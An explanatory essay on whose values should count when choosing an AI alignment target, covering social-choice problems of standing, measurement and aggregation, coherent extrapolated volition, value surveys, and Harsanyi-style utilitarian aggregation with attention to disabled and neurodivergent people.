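# Whose values count as human values when choosing an alignment target

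## Three choices behind the phrase "human values"

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides it into a technical question of how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative question of what those values or principles should be. He also asks who has the right to choose them, which is a political question as much as an ethical one.

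The phrase "human values" does little to settle whose values an AI system should be aligned with, because people value different things. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, observes that the usual definition of alignment leaves this question open. He would rather ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Many proposals assume that a typical person's values can represent everyone's. That assumption is riskiest for people whose bodies or minds are atypical, since a system that suits most people may suit them badly.

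### Alignment targets

An alignment target is whatever the makers of an AI system want it to pursue or respect. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines it more narrowly as a data structure that can be turned into an objective function, a formula that scores behaviour and that training tries to maximise. Under either definition, the makers must choose something definite to represent "human values" before training can start.

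The target may be one user's instructions, such as a request to book the cheapest train to Leeds. Following instructions literally can be dangerous, as in Gabriel's example of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. Researchers therefore usually aim at what the user meant. But a system that does what the user meant can still harm other people. Klingefjord and colleagues imagine a user who wants help persuading voters. Under competitive pressure, the model develops campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate.

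A second possibility is to pool people's ratings. A company pays people to compare pairs of answers, then fits a single scoring function to all their comparisons. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method treats the raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared right answer. When raters want different things, fitting one score to all of them settles the conflict by a rule that perhaps nobody chose.

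Developers can instead write a set of principles, often called a constitution, and have a language model judge answers by it. In one variant, members of the public propose principles and vote on them. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the resulting principles tend to be vague, citing "The AI should be fun" from one such exercise. A constitution also has the same difficulty as pooled ratings. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody has to combine many people's principles into one document and use discretion when two principles conflict.

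Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026) make the general point in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that once an AI system's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it becomes a problem of social choice. Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. The field goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and most of its literature is not about computers.

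### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) breaks the problem into three choices: standing, or whose values count; measurement, or how to find out what each of those people or other beings values; and aggregation, or how to combine their values into a single view the system can act on.

Familiar institutions make the same three choices. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), uses democracy and the market as examples. A democracy gives standing to eligible voters, measures their values by their ballots, and aggregates the ballots by a rule such as first-past-the-post. A market measures values by what people buy and gives the wealthy more weight because they have more to spend. The two can reach quite different results for the same population, and either result could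 arguably be called what society wants.

Baum illustrates standing with a self-driving car. Driving faster saves the occupants time, but driving slower uses less energy and does less environmental harm, which is better for almost everyone else. Suppose the manufacturer sends out a questionnaire and follows the majority's preference. The car may well drive fast if only the occupants receive the questionnaire, and may well slow down if everyone who breathes the air receives it. Only standing differs between the two cases, since measurement and aggregation stay the same. Baum cites work by Mersky and Samaras, who found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how an autonomous vehicle was programmed, which is not a trivial difference across all the world's cars.

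A design can exclude people without anyone intending it. For example, a manufacturer might let occupants pick a driving mode and have the car learn its default from their picks, which denies standing to everybody outside the car. The same is true of an assistant that follows one user's instructions, which Baum interprets as a social choice in which only that user has standing.

Other cases are harder. About a quarter of living people are under fifteen and cannot vote, and neither can future generations or animals. Some people would exclude those with violent or antisocial values, but Baum replies that a designer would first have to define who they are, and he cites Michel Foucault's history of madness to show how far ideas of mental illness have shifted. The same worry applies to any rule that denies standing to people because of a supposed mental defect, since such a rule depends on the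 psychiatry of its day.

People's values are hard to measure because they are not always consistent, and different methods can give different results. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving suggests that she wants speed, but if asked how she ought to drive, she would say that she should save energy. Either could be taken as her true view. Baum also cites a 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues of 41 studies of how people weigh the present against the future. The studies reported discount rates (how much less a person values a gain because it comes later) from minus 6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future does not matter at all. Some of that spread comes from differences in what people were asked to value, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to differences in procedure.

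Gabriel lists six things a designer might align a system with: a person's instructions, intentions, choices as revealed by behaviour, choices if they were rational and informed, well-being, or moral values. Designers can infer some of these from what people say and do, but others require a theory of what people would say under better conditions or of what is good for them. Some beings cannot answer questions at all, and Baum suggests that the only method for them may be a proxy who states their values on their behalf. He has animals and future generations in mind, but the problem also arises for some people with profound intellectual disabilities, and the choice of proxy may determine which values are attributed to them.

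Aggregation is difficult even when everyone has standing and has given a clear answer. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No option beats both of the others. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A designer can break the cycle by asking how strongly each person feels, but then needs a way to compare strength of feeling between people, which is itself hard to measure.

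Designers can also aggregate people's values without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from whoever talked to it, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better for Tay, but warns that equal votes can let a majority override a minority's interests.

### Why the designers must choose first

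Designers could leave these choices to the AI. A sufficiently capable system could study society, work out who ought to count and how, and act accordingly. Some designers find this attractive because they think it is wrong to impose their own ethics on everyone else. Baum suspects that others like it because they would rather not do ethics.

Baum replies that society has many aggregate views, one for each combination of standing, measurement and aggregation, so there is no single view for the system to discover. Before a system can ask society who should have standing, it needs to know whom to ask, how to ask them and how to count the replies, which are the same choices it was supposed to make. Baum compares this to asking who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and other countries, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. The argument also applies to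 coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system work out what people would want if they were wiser, because somebody must still decide which people to include.

The argument is sound: designers have to make a first choice about who counts, and that choice shapes whatever comes after. But it need not be permanent. The men's vote widened the electorate, and a designer could build in a procedure for revising who counts. Baum accepts that a social choice process can take up such questions once it is running. Designers who program in a fixed moral theory instead of using social choice also have to decide who counts. If they tell a system to maximise welfare, they must still say whose welfare, and whether that includes people not yet born.

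### Typical and minority profiles

A value profile is what a person cares about and how strongly. Two people who like both company and quiet can have different profiles if one will leave a party to get some peace and the other will put up with the noise. The typical profile is the one closest to the average, or the most common one, in a population. A minority profile is shared by a small part of the population and differs from the typical profile in ways that affect choices.

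The average profile of values in a group can differ from the most common one, and it may match no one's. For example, suppose ten people share a music player whose volume runs from 0 to 10. Five want it at 2 so they can read, and five want it at 8 so they can dance. The mean is 5, which nobody wants because it is too loud for reading and too soft for dancing.

Whether 5 is still a fair compromise depends on how people are affected as the volume moves away from what they want, which the mean does not record. If each person's annoyance grows with the square of that distance, 5 is the best single setting. Everyone is three steps away, for an annoyance of 9 each, whereas a setting of 2 would leave half the room at 0 and the other half at 36, an average of 18. If annoyance grows in proportion to distance, every setting from 2 to 8 produces the same total, so 5 is no better than the others. And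 if people can use the room only when the volume is within one step of what they want, 5 is useless to all ten, while 2 or 8 would suit five of them.

If nine people instead want 2 and one wants 8, the mean is 2.6. Here the typical profile does belong to real people, and they get nearly what they want. The tenth person, who has the minority profile, had standing, answered honestly and received equal weight, but moved the dial by only 0.6 of a step.

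### Disability, neurodivergence and well-being

In law and public health, disability now most commonly means a limitation that arises when a person's impairment interacts with barriers in their surroundings. An impairment is a feature of the body or mind, such as paralysed legs. Society adds the barriers, such as stairs without a ramp or an employer who will not interview a wheelchair user. Using this definition, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Disability and health* that about 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability.

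People have long disputed how much of disabled people's disadvantage comes from their bodies and minds and how much comes from exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* describes a medical model, which blames the first, and a social model, which blames the second. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British group, stated the social model in its strongest form in 1976: "it is society which disables physically impaired people". Critics answer that burdens such as pain or fatigue would remain in a society with no barriers.

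Neurodivergent people have minds that work in ways that depart from prevailing norms, as in autism and ADHD, while neurotypical people have minds that fit those norms. Praslova (2026), in *Fair foundations*, calls the neurotypical "a cultural moving target", since Viking raiders and modern Canadians would have different ideas of a normal mind. *A transdiagnostic approach to neurodiversity in a representative population sample* instead defines the terms by frequency, so that neurotypical people have the more common cognitive profiles and neurodivergent people the less common ones. Neither definition refers to values. An autistic person may have a typical value profile, and many people with minority value profiles are neither disabled nor neurodivergent.

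Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. Some philosophers equate it with pleasant experience or with getting what one wants, but according to Gabriel, the most common accounts also include goods such as health, security, autonomy and relationships. Well-being differs from what a person values, since people can care about things that do them no good.

### Five views

There are five main views on whose values should set the target:

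- Human beings share one set of values beneath their disagreements, and AI systems should aim at that.
- Everyone's preferences should count equally, and the target should be their sum.
- Only corrected preferences should count, meaning those a person would have without specified faults such as false beliefs.
- People with atypical minds and bodies are the authorities on their own good.
- Designers should not merge people's values into one target, and should build systems that reflect several value profiles.

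## The view that humans share one set of values

People who think humans share one set of values attribute most disagreement to different beliefs and circumstances. Two parents may both want to protect their child from measles but disagree about the vaccine because one believes it is dangerous. If most disputes are like this one, "human values" refers to one set of values, and it matters much less whose values an AI system learns from.

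### A common evolved psychology

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, argues from genetics that humans share a common psychology. A complex organ or mental faculty depends on many genes working together. If a faculty needs six genes, each carried by 10% of the population, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) inherits all six, so the genes bring almost no advantage and do not spread. Complex faculties therefore have to evolve one gene at a time, and each new gene spreads only once the genes it depends on are nearly universal. By the time dozens of genes support a faculty, every member of the species has some version of it, just as every bird in a species has wings even if some have smoother feathers than others.

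Yudkowsky applies this to the brain. Apart from some differences between the sexes, he expects all humans to have the same basic emotions and ways of thinking. As evidence he cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, traits such as telling stories and making promises that are so common that anthropologists hardly bother to report them. He adds that people in every known culture show joy, fear and disgust with the same facial expressions.

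Commenters on the essay found gaps in the genetics. A gene can spread even if only 20% of the population has the gene it depends on, provided it does no harm in everyone else. Some traits also persist because they are rare, as with gene variants that protect against a disease only while few people carry them. One commenter suspected that rare personality types survive this way. He also mentioned face blindness, which may affect 2% of people and long went unnoticed because people with it learned to hide it. Others reject the idea of a universal human nature. The biologist Michael Ghiselin, quoted in *Plea for human nature* (Machery, 2008), calls it "a superstition".

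Even if the genetics is right, it doesn't show that humans share one set of values. It implies that complex mental machinery is universal, but that machinery can be set differently in different people, just as two people with equally good hearing can want different amounts of noise. The argument also has the awkward consequence of making minds far from the common design look defective, because it explains the lack of a complex faculty mainly as the result of a mutation that disabled it.

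### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a superintelligent AI system should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on the parts where people's wishes agree. This alignment target relies on people having a good deal in common.

The process includes everyone alive when it starts, and the programmers get no more say than anyone else. It does not directly include animals or future generations at first, but they count to the extent that living people care about them. It may later include others directly, such as chimpanzees, if people's extrapolated wishes support it.

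The system predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", meaning that they had kept learning and arguing together. This can differ from what they say they want. Yudkowsky gives a small example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B.

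Each correction is supposed to remove a cause of disagreement. Knowing more settles disputes about facts, and thinking faster exposes bad solutions. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the system leaves the murder out of his volition. Yudkowsky also expects hatreds to cancel out across a population because they have different targets, while wishes for everyone to do well add up.

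The system tracks three ways a prediction can be weak. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a person might come to want any of several things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is today.

The system then aggregates people's wishes, giving agreement more weight when more people share it, when they feel strongly, and when their wishes are clear and predictable. Opposition reduces that weight, though muddled opposition reduces it less. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but if the system multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, each person in the 10% would have to count more than six times as much as each person in the 60%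 for the 10% to prevail.

Blocking an outcome takes less agreement than bringing one about. Ruling out one narrow possibility leaves all the others open, whereas steering humanity into one particular future closes off nearly everything else, so mistakenly bringing about an outcome usually does more harm than mistakenly blocking one. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant, wiser selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. That chance is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

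Where people's wishes do not converge, the system should leave the matter alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on an AI alignment website, gives an example. Nearly everyone would want an AI system not to kill them, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so the system should prevent the killing and let people choose their own toppings. If wishes converge on nothing at all, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try a slightly different way of extrapolating, but not force an answer. If that also fails, the system should shut down safely.

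This makes the proposal less dependent on shared values than it first appears. Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to find, and Arbital also expresses doubt that all humans are implicitly asking the same moral questions. The proposal requires people to agree on some important things, and where they differ, its rule is to do little.

### Can a minority block what it cannot bear?

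The blocking rule could help people with minority profiles. Suppose 95% of people would mildly like street lamps that greet every passer-by aloud, and 5% would find the noise unbearable. In a vote, the lamps win by 95 to 5. If the system weighs strength of feeling, and each opponent feels 20 times as strongly as each supporter, the opponents win by 100 to 95. If blocking takes only half as much weight as acting, they need to feel only about ten times as strongly. Arbital similarly argues that hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group strongly opposed to it should be able to prevent it.

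A veto protects people from new impositions but does little about neglect. A wheelchair user in a city full of stairs needs somebody to build ramps, and a veto can't make anyone do that. The veto also belongs to a predicted version of the person, so her actual objection may count for little if the system judges that it is muddled or that she would drop it if she knew more.

The rule is also less secure than it looks, because Yudkowsky changed his mind about it before he had finished the essay. He came to think that the system should perhaps let a large enough majority rewrite the whole procedure, since otherwise the programmers' first design would be too hard to improve. He accepts that 80% of humanity might then vote to exclude the other 20%, and calls this "a real possibility". He still refuses to write in a bill of rights, on the grounds that programmers who did so would be imposing their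 own morality on everyone. The safeguard he offers is an off switch, possibly in the hands of a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome before the system acts. (Giving extra weight to strong feeling has a danger of its own, since a malicious minority may feel strongly too.)

Yudkowsky considers letting each person's own extrapolated wishes govern that person's life, which would protect minorities better. His main objection is that humanity could later move from a collective system to an individual one, but could not move back. He also worries about infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease, who might not want to be "rescued" in the way the other 95% would define it. Extrapolating an infant's wishes alone might produce what he calls an "autistic super-infant". He also imagines people who would give "infants and autistics" private universes.

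Yudkowsky admits that the moral answer is not obvious, and that a later civilisation might let such minds go their own way. But the passage groups autistic people with infants, as if both had failed to finish developing into normal humans. He offers no evidence about what autistic people want. If a majority shared his assumption, the collective procedure could override an autistic person's objection on the grounds that a properly developed person would not object.

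### Defining values by evolution

A more recent proposal, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, keeps the idea of a common psychology but drops most of the extrapolation, because nobody knows whether that process would settle on one answer. It defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. These include a liking for flowers and mild temperatures, as well as the sense of fairness and other compromises that let people live in groups. An AI system could then study human values as it would any other part of biology. The proposal gives standing to every human being, and to some extent to dogs and cats.

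On this account, evolution supplies only a partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. If everyone prefers both A and B to C but people disagree about A and B, the partial ordering puts A and B above C and does not compare them with each other. A utility function, which gives every outcome a number, could fit this ordering by scoring A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0 or as 1, 2 and 0.

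One commenter objected that human values conflict, and that evolved values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe. The author replied that the definition covers only values that the great majority share. This avoids the objection, but it means that a value held only by a minority does not count as a "human value". An AI system that has to choose between conflicting values will need some other rule, and the definition does not specify which rule would be fair to that minority.

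The proposal also still relies on extrapolation. People evolved to love sugar when it was scarce, and now it makes some of them ill. When AI systems consider whether to serve the craving or the wish to be healthy, the author would have them apply Yudkowsky's test and discuss what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

### How alike people's values are

The best-known surveys of values use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) distinguishes ten types of value: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a structure because pursuing one type can help or hinder another. Someone who seeks excitement, for example, must often give up some security. Schwartz tested the theory on 97 samples from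 44 countries. A common structure would mean that people everywhere face similar trade-offs, though they could still resolve them differently.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how much value priorities vary between and within countries. They used three datasets, covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity varied as one would expect if each culture instilled its own shared values in its members.

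Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, measured similarity directly. They took answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries and compared groups on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values, moral attitudes and trust. For each pair of groups they calculated how far the two distributions of answers overlap. If both are bell curves of equal width, the overlap depends only on *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people within a group are spread out):

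overlap = 2Φ(−*d*/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The overlap is 80% when *d* is 0.5, which psychologists call a medium difference, and it is still 69% when *d* is 0.8, which they call a large one.

| Groups compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 97% |
| Age groups | 96% |
| Income groups | 96% |
| Education groups | 96% |
| Religious denominations | 91% |
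| Countries | 84% |

The average difference between two countries was 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, two people picked at random from the same country differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, nearly three times as much. Some of the difference between individuals is noise, because the survey asked only one question about each of Schwartz's values. Still, a person's nationality is a poor guide to what she values. The study did not group people by disability or neurodivergence, so its figures don't measure how much disabled or autistic people's answers overlap with everyone else's.

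Behaviour geneticists study why individuals differ. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences between people. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so a simple estimate doubles the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores for some value correlated at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.30, its heritability would be about 30%. Every value that behaviour geneticists have studied is heritable to some degree, though some kinds of value are more heritable than others.

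Twin studies suggest that people with the same information and upbringing would still differ somewhat in what they care about, which is evidence against the strongest version of the shared-values view. But heritability concerns only what varies between people, so these studies cannot show how large the differences are or how much people have in common. For example, genes build human legs, yet the heritability of having two legs is close to zero, because nearly everyone has two and most of those who do not have lost one to accident or illness.

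### Why similar people still clash

Countries' values can overlap heavily on average and still conflict sharply on one question. Hanel and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how justifiable they found things such as abortion and homosexuality. The median answer was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the Netherlands, and the two countries' answers overlapped by only 6%. If an AI system gets this question wrong when advising a gay teenager, being right about the other 21 variables does not make up for it.

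Two groups can also have overlapping values even when the people within each group disagree. If half the people in each of two rooms want loud music and half want quiet, the two groups' preferences overlap completely, but people in the same room still disagree about the volume. Similarly, a 97% overlap between women and men means that sex explains little of the disagreement, but plenty may remain among women and among men.

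A small difference in priorities can also produce opposite choices. Suppose a town is considering cameras that would add exactly as much security as they take away privacy. A resident who gives security 51% of the weight and privacy 49% will vote for the cameras, and a neighbour with the weights reversed will vote against them, even though their answers to a survey about their values would be almost the same. People with identical values can also come into conflict if they want the same house, or if each wants their own child to win the only scholarship.

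### Aligned with which humans?

That last kind of conflict is central to an objection by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Miller (2022) argues that researchers tend to imagine either one user or all of humanity, and overlook the many groups in between. He describes a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and cannot please all of them all the time. His other example is an AI system that advises a platoon on a battlefield with enemy soldiers and thousands of civilians. The platoon's lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers have different careers, families and attitudes to risk.

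Miller and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from evolution. Miller argues that natural selection gave people similar minds but interests that only partly overlap, even within a family. More knowledge will not necessarily remove the resulting conflicts, since two siblings may understand each other perfectly and still want the same inheritance.

Several people replied that an AI system could do much good without settling these conflicts. One wrote that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, such as saving a person dying of cancer. Another proposed that AI systems obey the relevant human authority within the limits of human rights law. Miller grants that people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault and assault worse than theft, but he doubts that this agreement goes far enough. He says that even a cure for ageing would offend the many people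 who think death is natural and necessary, and that some groups want humanity to die out.

The replies work better for a superintelligence that sets a few ground rules than for the household robot. Yudkowsky wanted his system to choose "a small set of universal background rules" and let people settle the details of their own lives. A robot that must decide whether to turn the television down for the grandparent or leave it up for the teenager can't stay out of the matter in this way, because doing nothing favours the teenager.

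Miller's other objection is that values differ in kind. A utility function can record a liking for a flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's refusal to eat pork as two numbers on the same scale. If it adds one point for each jelly bean and subtracts a million for eating pork, a million and one jelly beans would justify eating the pork, which a devout Muslim would find absurd. People often reject such trade-offs when they involve religious commandments or wedding vows, but accept them when choosing a hotel. Values also differ in how much they change over a lifetime and in how honestly people report them.

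A designer can stop large numbers of jelly beans from outweighing the ban on pork by letting their value level off, or by making the ban a constraint that the system checks before it compares anything else. Miller argues that either remedy works only if the designer or the system knows that the refusal is a taboo and not a strong dislike. He accepts that a powerful enough system might learn such distinctions from the whole record of human behaviour, but asks how anyone would check that it had learned them correctly. Yudkowsky agrees that human psychology does not run on utility functions, so this is a stronger objection to current training methods than to his proposal.

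A review of the field gives some support to both of Miller's complaints. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers on training AI systems to match human preferences, collected highly cited papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and read 94 that dealt with value alignment. Of these papers, 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87% relied on maximising a utility function, and 91% did not name any particular group of humans whose values a system should follow.

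The way they chose the papers partly explains these figures, since work that builds on preference training will naturally use preferences and scores. The readers also had to make judgement calls, and two readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Smart and colleagues take the last of these figures as a sign that researchers assume values are universal, though some may simply not have thought about the question. One team that had thought about it trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to follow instructions. It wrote that it had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with any broader notion of human values.

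## The view that everyone's preferences should be added up equally

When people's values conflict, a utilitarian would measure how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, add up the results with equal weight for everyone, and choose the outcome with the highest total. Economists call these measures utilities. Jeremy Bentham made the idea famous in the eighteenth century, and in *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) also finds it in the writings of Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fifth century BC. This method works even if people share no values, but it needs a common scale for measuring their preferences.

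### Russell's proposal

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes building AI systems on three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, since they may know something about their preferences that it has not learned.

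Russell counts anything a person might care about as a preference, "from pizza to paradise". In a passage Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell suggests that machines could learn a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

Russell thinks a machine must consider people other than its owner. He imagines a household robot, Robbie, that cares only about its owner, Harriet. Robbie pushes in at the supermarket checkout, then walks past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. A robot that cares equally about everyone causes a different problem. Harriet comes home starving, and Robbie announces that it is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell accepts that a robot will need some extra loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to how much the owner paid. This is a large exception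 to equal weighting, and it favours people who can afford robots.

### The case for equal weight

The view's main attraction for people with minority profiles is that nobody has to be normal to count. If fluorescent lights hurt a woman, her dislike of them goes into the total at full strength, even if nobody shares it and no doctor can explain it. Designers also have no business telling her what she ought to want. Russell takes this principle from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". (Harsanyi made an exception for malicious preferences.)

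Adding up preferences doesn't require everyone to live alike. Russell told Gardels that if a machine's action affected only people in China, its choice would reflect their preferences, and likewise for Americans. Trade-offs arise only when a choice affects both groups, and they do so no matter who decides. By the same reasoning, a system that controls the lights in one woman's flat would follow her wishes, however unusual.

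But people also have preferences about how others behave. Suppose an autistic man flaps his hands when he is happy, and 90 people on his train are slightly embarrassed to see it. If stopping would make him 12 units worse off and each of them 1 unit better off, stopping him would raise the total by 78 units. Their embarrassment isn't malicious, so Harsanyi's exception for malicious preferences does not protect him. Amartya Sen's condition of liberalism would protect him, because it leaves some matters to the individual whatever others want. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) defends this condition for personal AI systems, such as a phone that blocks nudity because its owner objects to it. A utilitarian would have to add the condition as a separate rule, and Sen proved that it can conflict with the principle that a group should choose what all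 its members prefer.

Seth Baum discusses two other reasons for drawing on everyone's values. The procedural reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, as in the American slogan "no taxation without representation". It would therefore be unfair for designers to build in their own ethics. The wise-crowd reason is that many people together may judge better than one person alone. Baum points out a tension between the two reasons. Anyone who says that crowds judge better needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, but by the procedural argument, designers shouldn't impose such a standard.

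The procedural reason is better for people with unusual values than the wisdom-of-crowds reason. A crowd can accurately guess the number of beans in a jar because individual mistakes cancel out, but someone whose preferences are far from the average has not made a mistake. Baum thinks even the procedural reason supports the view only weakly, since designers still have to decide whom to include and how to count their preferences.

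### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this explains why a designer should add utilities, as opposed to multiplying them or looking only at the worst-off person. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Bentham told his readers to sum everyone's good without saying why. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied an argument. It concerns prospects, which are options with uncertain results, and it makes three assumptions:

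- Each person's ranking of prospects follows the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty.
- The overall ranking, which says what is better all things considered, follows the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

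U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here u₁(x) is the first person's utility from outcome x, w₁ is a positive weight, and so on for all n people. One prospect is better overall than another if it has a higher expected U, which is the average of U over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. For each of them, a banana scores 1 and a coconut scores 0, and gambles determine the scores in between. If Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, an apple scores 0.6 for her. Suppose a strawberry scores 0.5 for Bob. On the overall scale, the outcome where both get a banana scores 1, and the outcome where both get a coconut scores 0.

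A coin toss can decide which fruit Ann and Bob get in two ways. In a joint toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In a split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of her apple and Bob has a 50% chance of his strawberry. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the third assumption they are equally good overall. The value of both getting their fruit therefore equals the value of Ann alone getting hers plus the value of Bob alone getting his, which is why the formula is a sum.

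People who care about equality may reject that step, because the split toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something better, and the joint toss never does. Greaves mentions this as a principled reason to doubt the third assumption.

The theorem also assumes that people agree about the facts. In Russell's example, Alice is sure it will rain and wants to see a film, while Bob is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both accept a plan to do whichever suits the weather, because each expects to get their own way. Russell says that when beliefs differ, each person's weight must change over time according to how well their beliefs predict what happens. If they started with equal weights, and Alice put the chance of rain at 80% and Bob at 20%, rain would give her four times his weight. People may therefore not keep equal weights, and those with poor information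 lose influence.

### Comparing one person's feelings with another's

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Ann and Bob have one banana and one coconut to share. Giving Ann the banana has overall score w, and giving it to Bob has score v. The argument shows that w and v add up to 1, but a moral view with w = 0.99 and v = 0.01 satisfies every assumption.

Harsanyi thought an impartial agent should give everyone's utilities equal weight. But equal weights are meaningless unless the units are comparable between people, since doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight changes no decision. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Sen and John Weymark also object that utilities derived from preferences between gambles may not measure well-being at all. Greaves considers this mostly a dispute about words, because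 earlier utilitarians had no exact scale of well-being that Harsanyi's utilities could fail to match.

People's choices do not reveal how large their utilities are compared with other people's. Russell notes that if Alice thinks a lollipop exactly makes up for a pinprick, the two might be worth +1 and −1 to her or +1000 and −1000, and she would behave the same way. The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow concluded that nobody can compare utilities between people.

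Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most. They judge from what they know of each person's tastes, upbringing and experience. Harsanyi admits that these estimates can be badly wrong, especially for people from a very different background, and he doubts that he could ever tell whether admirers of some obscure abstract art truly enjoy it or deceive themselves. He thinks few important decisions depend on cases this hard. But for people with atypical senses, ordinary decisions about lighting or noise may depend on equally hard comparisons, because others can't easily imagine what they feel.

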